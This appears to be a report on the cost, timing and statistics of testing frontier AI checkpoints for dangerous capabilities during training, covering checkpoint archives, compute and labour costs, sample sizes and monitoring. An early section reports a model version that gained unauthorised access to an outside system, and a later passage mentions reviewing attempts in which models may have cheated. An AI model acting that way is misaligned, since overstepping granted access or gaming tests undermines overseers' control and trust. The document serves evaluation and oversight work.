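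*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside tester SecureBio, gives more exact dates, though only for the last three weeks before release. SecureBio got access on October 26, received updated candidates on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before release. When OpenAI switched off its separate biological filters, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA-synthesis screening, but an updated one refused them all. Because two versions supplied within weeks of each other behaved so differently, a test result needs to identify the exact variant.

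### Keeping enough to date a late discovery

A developer may learn of a problem long after training. In August 2026, while assembling old test transcripts for METR, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January. Anthropic's first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed the incident. The stored transcripts recorded what that version had done. To find out what else it could have done, a developer would also need its weights, which a policy of deleting intermediate checkpoints after six months would already have removed.

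For the hypothetical run, the developer could keep one copy of the weights per day, increasing to four per day during the last 10 days, when the data change and the learning rate falls. It could also keep the optimizer state every 10 days, including just before the data change, so that it can resume training or anneal a branch from those points.

| What to keep | Number | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, once a day | 100 | 400 terabytes |
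| Extra weights in the last 10 days | 30 | 120 terabytes |
| Optimizer state and master weights, every 10 days | 10 | 240 terabytes |
| Total | | 760 terabytes |

At $20 per terabyte per month, this archive costs about $15,000 a month, or $182,000 a year, which is about the cost of five hours of training. Storing recent full checkpoints for crash recovery costs extra, but the developer can delete old ones as it saves new ones. After pretraining, the developer should keep every version of the model that it tests, gives to staff or sends to an outside evaluator.

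Suppose a new way of prompting the finished model reveals a dangerous capability two months after the run, and the developer wants to know when the model acquired it. A binary search through the 100 daily copies takes at most seven tests, but each test has to wait for the previous result. At four days per result, the search could take 28 days. The developer could instead test nine copies at once, from days 10, 20, ..., 90, to find the 10-day period in which the model acquired the capability, then test the nine copies within that period to find the day. This takes up to 18 tests but only eight days, if the developer has enough chips and staff to run nine tests together.

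The developer must use the new prompting method on every copy, because comparing the finished model's new score with the old score from day 60 wouldn't show whether the model or the test had improved. If the day-60 copy also shows the capability when retested, the original test missed it, and other results from that test need checking. For these comparisons, the archive should include the test questions, prompts, software tools and full transcripts as well as the scores.

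Once the developer knows the date, it can look up who had access to the model from then on and check whether security was adequate.

The main argument against a large archive is the risk of theft, since even a day-60 copy took $50 million of computing to produce. But the archive doesn't need to be as accessible as the recovery copies, so the developer can encrypt it, store it away from the training cluster and require two people to approve each use. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI added encrypted checkpoints in response to that model's cyber capabilities. The developer has to decrypt an archived copy to test it, so it also has to secure the machines it uses for testing.

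## Pricing an evaluation in compute, time and labour

Storing checkpoints costs so little that a developer can keep far more than it will ever test. The number it can test depends on how much compute, elapsed time and labour each test requires. For a frontier model, compute is usually the easiest of the three to provide.

### The compute formula

Of training's six operations per active parameter per token, a test needs only the two that make the prediction, so its compute is

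2 × active parameters × generated tokens.

The hypothetical model has 200 billion active parameters, so each token it writes takes 4 × 10¹¹ operations. Suppose the developer sets 1,000 tasks and allows ten attempts at each, and the model writes 200,000 tokens per attempt. The evaluation then produces 2 billion tokens and takes 8 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.0017% of the 4.8 × 10²⁵ that training takes.

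The test's share of chip time is larger than its share of compute, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train. During training, a chip fetches a weight from memory and applies it to thousands of tokens at once. An agent writes one token at a time, so the chip must fetch the weights again for each token and spends much of its time waiting for memory. Running many attempts in parallel reduces the waiting. If generation still reaches only a tenth of training's efficiency, the test uses 0.017% of the run's chip time, which is 5,600 chip-hours or $14,000. A hundred such tests would use 1.7% and cost $1.4 million.

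This works out at $7 per million tokens. For comparison, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) lists September 2025 prices of $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 and $75 for Claude Opus 4.1. Public prices include a profit margin, and the sizes of those models are secret, so the comparison is only a rough check on the assumed efficiency.

Dividing the test's compute by the training compute cancels out the number of parameters and leaves the number of generated tokens divided by three times the number of training tokens. The same test therefore takes more compute relative to training when a model is trained on less text. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) quotes a warning by Perlitz and colleagues that evaluating checkpoints can cost more than pretraining. Their example was Pythia, whose models were each trained on 300 billion tokens. Under the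 assumptions above, giving the 2-billion-token test to all 154 checkpoints of one Pythia model would take 3.4 times as much chip time as pretraining it. For the hypothetical model, 154 tests would take 2.6% of the chip time used for pretraining.

### Costs outside the formula

An agent works in steps, and at each step the model needs the whole transcript so far. Good software stores the model's intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process the transcript again. Without this storage, a model that writes 200,000 tokens in 100 equal steps would reread 9.9 million tokens, about 50 times as many as it writes. Chips can process existing text much faster than they generate new text, but even if the rereading ran as efficiently as training, it would raise the cost of the test from $14,000 to about $83,000. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, raised its agents'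 limit from 15 messages to 30 or 50 and found that token use often grew faster than the limit, partly because of repeated context.

The agent also needs a secure sandbox, and a developer with the chips and tasks ready can still be unable to start a hacking test because the sandbox isn't strong enough. After the security incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. In mid-August, many training and evaluation jobs for Astra were still waiting to move to more secure environments, although safety work had priority.

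Some attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the model. On three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found a crashing browser, a missing file or a similar obstacle in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Someone has to find these failures, fix the cause and rerun the attempts. The team also had to discard one set of results it had already paid for, because the scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its attempts) contained examples from the benchmark.

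The training formula also gives the compute needed to fine-tune a checkpoint to bring out its abilities. Fine-tuning on one billion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, or about $2,100 at training efficiency. Writing and checking the examples probably costs far more, although the developer can reuse them on later checkpoints.

Grading can cost very little or more than the attempts themselves. A simple program can check whether an agent found a hidden password, but PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce 20 research papers, has 8,316 grading criteria. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the PaperBench attempts cost about $8,000 with OpenAI's o1 model. Grading them with the smaller o3-mini adds $1,320, while using o1 would add about $16,600.

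### Published prices and durations

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard gives the most detailed public figures for agent tests. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. The attempts used 2.5 billion tokens, about 115,000 each. The team cut the time from weeks to hours by spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines.

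Costs varied widely between benchmarks, from an average of $13 per evaluation on the cheapest to more than $450 on the most expensive, which tests web browsing. On the web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The team never ran Claude Opus 4.1 on it because they expected that to cost about $20,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks at roughly $800. By October 2026 the leaderboard's data covered 29,923 attempts and 54 models, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found only nine models with results on every benchmark and attributed the gaps to the expense.

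*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* collects prices for other tests as well:

| Test | What one evaluation involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software repairs | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Research questions that need web search | $8 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | 7 AI research tasks, up to 8 hours each | $140 to $840, for chips alone |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions, 24 hours each | About $5,500 |
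| PaperBench | 20 papers to reproduce, 12 hours each | About $9,500 |

Most of these prices are for a single pass. Running the evaluation eight times would give a much better idea of how reliably a model succeeds, but it would cost eight times as much. It needn't take any longer, since the developer can do the runs in parallel.

These sums are small next to an $84 million training run, but the time evaluations take is a more serious obstacle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures the length of tasks a model can complete. Staff first set up access, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small set of tasks. They then launch about 1,000 attempts, six at each task in a larger set. These should finish in about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair,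 and several people review attempts in which the model may have cheated.

A developer that tests successive checkpoints of its own model can avoid some of that work, because the sandboxes and scaffold are already running. It still has to do the review, and it should occasionally check whether a newer checkpoint does better with different prompts or tools.

METR's costs are harder to determine. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked for the cost of running its benchmark on each model, METR replied that the figures were not simple to compare.

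### Larger budgets raise scores and costs

The resources a test needs depend partly on how many tokens the evaluator lets an agent use before it has to stop. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports how much this limit affects results on hacking tasks. The institute measures the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

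About 8% of the tasks in AISI's set of narrow hacking challenges required at least 10 million tokens to solve. Taking over a larger simulated network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model did it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Models run out of tokens first on long tasks, so a small token budget hides the abilities that a safety threshold is likely to concern. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. If a developer keeps the same small budget throughout a run, its test may understate the abilities of late checkpoints more than those of early ones.

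More tokens don't improve results on every benchmark. AISI found that on HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that agents benefit most from extra tokens when they can check their own work, for instance by running an exploit. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that improve another model by training it further. On the hardest mathematics benchmark, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agents spent the tokens refining their first strategy instead of finding a better one.

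Kapoor and colleagues also found that higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. This is weak evidence against a large token budget for hacking tests, because the high setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, while AISI's gains came from budgets of millions of tokens.

The cost grows in proportion to the budget. The table shows the cost of running 100 tasks with five attempts each on the hypothetical model, at $7 per million tokens. The last column assumes that the model writes 100 tokens per second in a single sequence.

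| Tokens per attempt | Cost of 500 attempts | Time for one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | $700 | 33 minutes |
| 2.5 million | $8,750 | 7 hours |
| 50 million | $175,000 | 5.8 days |
| 1 billion | $3.5 million | 116 days |

These are high estimates of both cost and time, because evaluators often count text that the model rereads towards the budget. The bottom row is still realistic, since AISI mentions a recent model that used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild an existing program, which would have taken an engineer weeks.

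### Why time can run out before compute

The 50-million-token test uses 0.2% of the training budget but takes almost 6% of the run's 100 days. More chips can't fix this, because each step of an attempt depends on the result of the one before, as when an agent has to find a flaw before it can exploit it.

*Timely Machine* (2026) divides the length of an attempt into the time the model spends generating text and the time it waits for tools. Waiting can be the larger part if the agent scans a network, compiles a program or trains a small model, and faster text generation doesn't shorten it. A whole test lasts at least as long as its longest attempt, and at least as long as the total chip-hours divided by the number of chips.

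The first test of 10,000 attempts needs 5,600 chip-hours, which would take a day on 233 chips or four hours on 1,400. If the developer stopped training and used all 14,000 chips, dividing the chip-hours evenly would give 24 minutes, but a single attempt takes 33 minutes even if its tools respond instantly. Adding chips beyond roughly 10,000 therefore doesn't make this test finish sooner.

The developer can shorten a test by replacing one long attempt with several shorter ones run in parallel, up to a point. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested this on a shape-packing puzzle with a total of 100 million tokens. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, and beat ten short sessions by 355. On the usual scale, those margins mean winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. At 100 tokens per second, one session would take almost twelve days,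 three would take just under four, and ten would take little more than one. This was one puzzle, in which any session can produce a complete answer. Splitting is riskier for an attack in which the agent needs days of accumulated knowledge about one network.

### What people have to do

Some labour is a one-off cost. METR pays people to attempt its tasks to learn how long they take. David Rein, a researcher there, estimated in episode 47 of the AXRP podcast (2026) that this had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars for the main set of tasks, and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. Creating the tasks was harder and more expensive. A developer can spread such costs over every checkpoint it tests, until the tasks become too easy for the model.

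METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more, but by May it was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. METR's update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs, so a developer needs experts each time it runs a test like that.

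Human trials take the most labour. To find out whether a model helps people with a biological or cyber task, researchers randomly assign participants the model or a weaker tool, such as a search engine or an older model, and compare the results. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design in AI research. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours.

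A trial measuring how much a model helps novices with a biology task might need 60 participants for two eight-hour days. At $50 an hour each, they would cost $48,000, on top of paying experts to design the task and grade the answers. Running the model would cost almost nothing by comparison. Recruitment could take weeks, and the next checkpoint needs new people or a new task, because someone who has attempted the task once is no longer a novice. Expert testing is slow even without such a trial, and SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days.

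### The price of continuous monitoring

The cost of monitoring depends on how much the model does. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. Suppose the hypothetical model writes 1 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning, at $7 per million. Generating them costs $7 million, and monitoring them at the 20% rate adds $1.4 million, which would cover 100 of the $14,000 tests. Monitoring the tests too, as OpenAI does, would raise the price of each to about $16,800.

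This spending comes on top of the cost of testing checkpoints, because monitoring records only what a model happens to do, whereas testers give it a dangerous task and help it do its best. During pretraining, the model's abilities grow, but it takes no actions that could be monitored.

### How often each kind of test is affordable

For the hypothetical run, the costs and durations suggest roughly these frequencies:

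| Frequency | Kind of test | Cost per test | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every few hours | Short questions with known answers | About $80 | Half an hour |
| Every few days | Agent tasks that a program can grade, with up to a few million tokens per attempt | $9,000 to $83,000 | 1 to 4 days |
| A few times per run | Very long attempts, new fine-tuning, expert review and human trials | $175,000 or more, plus staff | 2 weeks or more |

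The price in the first row is for 1,000 questions with four 2,000-token answers each. The formula gives $56, but the 4 terabytes of weights have to fit in the chips' memory, which takes at least 50 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Using 64 chips for half an hour, including the time to load the weights, costs $80. Repeating this every four hours throughout the run would cost $48,000.

Running agent tests every three days would cost about $460,000 at $14,000 each, or 0.5% of the training budget. The same schedule would cost $2.7 million if the software rereads every transcript from the beginning, so avoiding this would save more than testing slightly less often. Using fewer tasks would also save money but make the results somewhat less precise. Pretraining checkpoints need some fine-tuning before these tests.

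A full evaluation might cost about $320,000: $175,000 for the long attempts, $48,000 for a human trial and $96,000 for eight specialists working for two weeks at $150 an hour. Three evaluations come to about 1.1% of the training budget, so the developer could afford more. But three evaluations take up six of the specialists' 14 weeks during the run, and the specialists also have to investigate surprising results from the cheaper tests.

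The long lag also limits how much protection full evaluations provide. If the developer runs one every 33 days and needs two weeks to get a result and a day to act on it, a capability that only a full evaluation can detect could go unaddressed for 48 days. Agent tests every three days, with results in two days, would reduce that to six days for any capability they can detect.

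## Measuring how small a change an evaluation can detect

Suppose the hypothetical model solves 10 of 100 hacking tasks on day 40 and 16 of 100 on day 50. Its score has risen by 6 percentage points, but the model may not have improved. If its true success rate had stayed the same, the scores on two tests of this size would still differ by at least 6 points about one time in five. A test that usually misses the change that matters adds to a schedule's cost but does little to shorten the exposure window.

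### Where the error comes from

Three things can move a checkpoint's score without any lasting change in ability. The tasks the developer chose may suit the model better or worse than hacking tasks in general. The model answers partly at random, so it can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Finally, checkpoint noise can make one checkpoint do slightly better than its neighbours.

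If the developer makes K attempts at each of n tasks, the variance of the score is roughly

(variance between tasks + variance between attempts / K) / n + checkpoint variance.

The square root of this sum is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true success rate. Adding tasks reduces the first two kinds of error, while adding attempts reduces only the second. Some checkpoint noise also averages out over tasks, but a shift that affects many tasks together remains unless the developer tests several checkpoints.

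With one attempt per task, and leaving checkpoint noise aside, the formula becomes

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the success rate. For a 20% success rate on 100 tasks, the standard error is 4 points, and the measured score will be within about 8 points of the true rate 95% of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

Repeating each task makes a score more precise, but only up to a limit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which a model's chance of solving each task is spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Two attempts per task cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. With 1,000 such tasks and ten attempts at each, the standard error is 1 point. A developer that treated the 10,000 attempts as independent would calculate 0.5 points, half the correct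 value.

The tasks may not be independent either. If 200 hacking tasks use only 20 simulated networks, a model that understands one network may solve all ten tasks that use it. Miller found a large effect of this kind in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, as if the test had only about a ninth as many independent questions.

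### How many tasks a comparison needs

The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a test will usually find, at a stated false-alarm rate. "Usually" conventionally means 80% of the time, a figure known as the test's power. To tell a success rate of p₁ from one of p₂, the developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent tasks per checkpoint. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, counting false falls as well as false rises, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. To tell 10% from 20%, this gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200 tasks.

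| Tasks per checkpoint | Smallest rise from 10% that the test will usually find |
|---|---|
| 50 | 22 points |
| 100 | 15 points |
| 200 | 10 points |
| 400 | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points |

These figures assume different tasks for each checkpoint. If both checkpoints attempt the same tasks, the developer can compare them task by task, so a task that is easy or hard for both no longer adds to the error. The variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance between the two sets of results. With a correlation of 0.5, about 100 tasks are enough to tell a 10% success rate from a 20% one. If the later checkpoint solves every task the earlier one solved, 71 are enough.

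Two models' scores on the same tasks typically seem to have a correlation of about 0.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models task by task. On most tests, the variance of the difference between two models was about the same as the variance of one model's score, which is half what it would be without pairing. Checkpoints from one run should be at least as similar as two separate models, so pairing should help at least as much when comparing them.

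A developer can also compare a score with a fixed warning level instead of with another measured score. Only the score then contains error, and about 85 tasks are enough to tell a true rate of 20% from a warning level of 10%.

### What zero successes can rule out

These calculations assume that errors follow a normal distribution. This works for large tests with middling scores, but the most dangerous tasks are expensive to write, so tests contain few of them, and a model often fails them all. With zero successes, the standard error formula gives √(0 × 1/n) = 0, which wrongly implies that the model can never succeed.

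In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small evaluations with known true success rates. Normal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. The paper recommends either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which works well near 0% and 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail scores, after tests on simulated and real results. Miller's formulas are still good for planning a large test, but a developer shouldn't use them to put error bars on a score near zero.

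If a model fails every task, the developer can calculate an upper limit on its true success rate. If the true success rate is p, the chance of failing all of n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 40 tasks, that chance is 5% when p is 7.2%, so a model that fails all 40 could still have a true success rate of about 7%.

| Tasks, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
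| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 600 | 0.5% |

Even the last row may not be reassuring, because an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. Ten attempts at each of 40 tasks are not equivalent to 400 separate tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to fail together. The limit also accounts only for chance. If the software gave the model a broken tool, 600 failures would not measure the model's ability.

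### How much scores vary in practice

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, measured checkpoint noise almost in isolation. They tested the last ten checkpoints of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They took the option with the highest length-adjusted probability as the model's answer, without random sampling. The standard deviation of accuracy across the ten checkpoints was 0.1 points on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, but 0.95 points on OpenBookQA, which has 500, and 1.9 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

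A steady score can still be imprecise. At this model's accuracy, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 0.4 points on MMLU and 2.2 points on OpenBookQA, several times the variation between checkpoints. When the developer uses the same questions each time, that error doesn't show up as variation between checkpoints, because it moves every score in the same direction.

By contrast, *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) singles out BoolQ as a test with low statistical error but high checkpoint noise, so adding questions would not make its scores much steadier. In the same paper, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a science exam, varied over a range of 1.7 points during its last 30 checkpoints.

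To see whether this variation reflects wider randomness in training, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models of that size, changing the random starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores differed more between these runs also tended to vary more between the final checkpoints of one run. A developer can therefore estimate checkpoint noise from its own recent checkpoints, without training extra models. The study used small models and ordinary exams, so the developer would need to measure the noise in its own hacking and biology tests.

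Randomness in the model's answers affects scores much more on agent tests. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. They tested each model with two scaffolds and two randomness settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With only 50 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be nearly 5 points.

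Choosing the most likely token each time did not remove this variation. One model still scored from 19.8% to 25.2%, because small numerical differences in how the chips process a batch can change a token. On one repair task, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one searched a single file and failed while the other searched the whole folder and succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median level of variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures account only for random variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, so a claim about software repair in general would also have to account for the choice of tasks.

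### False alarms over a whole run

A 5% false-alarm rate is low for a single test, but false alarms become likely over many tests. If the developer tests 20 checkpoints and the model never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the tests are independent. Testing for three dangerous capabilities at each checkpoint raises it to 95%. Reusing the same tasks makes the results less independent, which lowers these figures, but a set of tasks that happens to be too easy could then cause repeated false alarms.

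The simplest correction is to divide the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests then has a rate of 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm during the run falls to about 5%. But telling 10% from 20% with the same power takes about 370 tasks per checkpoint instead of 200.

Retesting after an alert uses fewer tasks. Suppose the model's usual success rate is 10% and the developer wants to detect a rise to 20%. The developer gives each checkpoint 50 tasks. If the model solves at least 9, the developer gives the same checkpoint 100 unused tasks and treats the rise as real if the model solves at least 16 of them. If the success rate has not risen, 5.8% of checkpoints need a retest and 4.0% of retests confirm the alert, so the chance of a confirmed false alarm over 20 checkpoints is about 4.5%. The average checkpoint then needs only 56 tasks, but the two tests together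 detect a true rate of 20% only 60% of the time.

The developer should set the retesting rule in advance, because otherwise it could dismiss any alert by retesting until it got a low score. It should also leave the first score out of the second calculation. That score triggered the retest because it was high, so it was probably raised partly by luck, and the next score is likely to be lower even if the rise is real. Retesting also adds to the evaluation lag. If it takes two days, the developer can take simple precautions in the meantime, such as limiting who can use the checkpoint.

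### Adding up evidence across checkpoints

A developer may also want to look at results as they come in, stopping early if the model is clearly dangerous or adding tasks if the score is borderline. Ordinary error bars don't allow this, because their guarantee holds only for a number of questions fixed in advance (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*). Someone who checks after every question and uses the results to decide when to stop will get more false alarms than planned.

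Sequential tests solve this problem by keeping a running total. To test whether the success rate is still 10% or has risen to 20%, the developer starts with a total of 1. It multiplies the total by 0.2/0.1 = 2 after each success and by 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 after each failure. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1, so the total doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks. If the true rate is 20%, the total reaches 20 after about 70 tasks on average.

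Statisticians call such multipliers e-values. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that e-values remain valid when multiplied across rounds of testing, whereas p-values lose their guarantee when testers use earlier results to decide what to do next. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends e-values for continuous monitoring, where an alarm may need to go off at any moment.

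A plain running product is poor at detecting a capability that appears late. After 300 tasks at a 10% success rate, it has typically fallen to about 1/60,000. If the model's success rate then doubles, the product needs more than 300 further tasks to reach 20. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) points to e-detectors, a version of the method designed to find such changes.

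The cumulative-sum chart, a tool from factory quality control, is an older solution to the same problem. After each test, the developer subtracts a reference level from the number of successes and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the developer resets it to zero, so a long run of low scores can't hide a later rise. For tests of 50 tasks, with a usual success rate of 10% and a rate of concern of 20%, a good reference level is 7 successes. If the model solves 6, 8, 9 and then 10 tasks, the totals after each test are 0, 1, 3 and 6.

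The table compares two rules that each have about a 6% chance of a false alarm over 20 checkpoints. The first raises an alert when any single test reaches 12 successes out of 50. The second raises an alert when the chart's total reaches 6. The figures assume that the developer draws new tasks at random each time.

| New success rate | Tests until an alert, each test alone | Tests until an alert, cumulative-sum chart |
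|---|---|---|
| 15% | 16 | 8 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The chart halves the delay in detecting a small, lasting rise but doesn't help with a large jump, which a single test would catch anyway. Since the chart works best with new tasks and paired comparisons need the same tasks each time, a developer could keep a fixed set for measuring the trend and draw from a larger bank for the chart and for retests.

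### Choosing tasks to suit the model

A task that the model always fails, or always solves, reveals almost nothing about whether it has improved. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, puts a number on this. It gives each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model of ability θ answers correctly with probability

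p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

and the information from its answer is a² × p(1 − p). A question that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly is about 13 times as informative as an equally discriminating one that it has a 2% chance of answering correctly.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, chose questions for pretraining checkpoints using estimates of each question's difficulty and discrimination. They made these estimates from the results of 102 other models. During a test, their program repeatedly picks the most informative remaining question, given the answers so far. They tried it on six benchmarks and six training runs, with 61 to 94 checkpoints from each run.

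Relative to their overall gain, the training curves fluctuated about a third as much with 50 questions chosen this way as with 50 random questions. They were also steadier than curves based on 500 random questions. The program could stop as soon as its estimate was precise enough, which took around 20 questions early in one run and more than 80 in the middle. It also mostly avoided questions with wrong answer keys, which tend to have low discrimination.

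Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the method to six safety benchmarks, including one with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons. Where a small selection of questions could closely reproduce the full test's ranking of models, the method cut the number of questions by at least 80%. But ranking different models is easier than detecting a small change between neighbouring checkpoints, so the method could save fewer questions when used on checkpoints.

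The method is weakest on tasks that no earlier model has solved, which is where a frontier developer needs it most. There is no evidence of how hard these tasks are. Hofmann and colleagues note that they all get the same maximum difficulty, so the program can't choose sensibly among them for a model stronger than its predecessors. Wang adds that when answers vary a lot between attempts, a few questions can't give a reliable signal. Hsu and Shekhar found that choosing questions at random sometimes narrowed the uncertainty about a score more than careful selection did.

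Adaptive selection also takes time, because each choice depends on the previous answer. Thirty agent tasks of seven hours each would take almost nine days in sequence, compared with seven hours in parallel. Adaptive selection therefore suits short questions better. For agent tasks, the developer could choose a fixed set in advance, mostly tasks that recent checkpoints solve some of the time, with some harder ones to detect a sudden improvement.

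### Many small tests or a few large ones

Suppose the developer can run an average of 20 agent tasks per day throughout the 100-day run, either in daily tests or in larger, less frequent ones. In the table, the model's usual success rate is 10%, and the alert level for each schedule keeps the chance of any false alarm during the run below 5%. The wait is the time from the rise in ability until the developer saves the checkpoint that triggers the alert, so it excludes the evaluation lag and reaction time.

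| Schedule | Alert level | Average wait if success rises to 20% | Average wait if success jumps to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks every day | 8 successes | 31 days | 0.5 days |
| 100 tasks every 5 days | 20 successes | 7 days | 2.5 days |
| 200 tasks every 10 days | 33 successes | 6 days | 5 days |
| 400 tasks every 20 days | 56 successes | 10 days | 10 days |
| 20 tasks every day, on a cumulative-sum chart | Total of 8, with a reference level of 3 | 8 days | 0.7 days |

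If the developer judges each daily test on its own, testing ten times as often means taking about five times as long to notice a doubling of the success rate, because a 20-task test with a strict alert level catches the doubling only 3% of the time. When tests are T days apart, the average wait is T × (1/q − 1/2) days, where q is the chance that one test catches the change. Shortening the interval therefore helps only if q doesn't fall too far.

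Pooling the daily results on a chart avoids most of this loss. It takes about two days longer than the 10-day schedule to detect the doubling, but more than four days less to detect the large jump. Since a developer can't know which kind of change to expect, this is the best schedule in the table for tests that take little work to set up. It is less attractive if each test needs hours of expert review, which the developer would have to pay for every day.

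Pooling also averages out checkpoint noise, which a large test of one checkpoint can't do. In one of Wang's examples, two models started from the same checkpoint and were then trained differently. In a task-by-task comparison on SWE-bench Verified, single checkpoints of the two models differed by 1.7 standard errors, which chance alone would produce about 9% of the time. Averaging each model's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in 2,000 comparisons. Heineman and colleagues also found that averaging scores over time made it easier to predict, partway through training, which of two models would finish ahead.

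The developer can pool results only if it keeps the prompts, tools and token limits the same. It should also not pool results across a change in training data, because a week of low scores before the change could dilute the first high scores after it.

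## Using cheaper signals between full evaluations

A full evaluation of the hypothetical model takes two weeks or more, so the developer can run only a few in 100 days. Between them, it can track proxies, which are measurements that take less time and effort and tend to change as a model nears a dangerous capability. A proxy is useful as a warning only if it changes early enough to leave time for a better test and the developer knows how often it is wrong.

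### Loss on held-out text

The proxy that takes the least compute is the model's prediction error, or loss, on text held out of the training data. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. For each token, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average over all tokens is the loss, also called log-perplexity. At a loss of 0.91, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 40% (e^−0.91). At 0.76, it gives about 47%. Measuring the hypothetical model's loss on a million tokens takes less than a second of arithmetic on the cluster.

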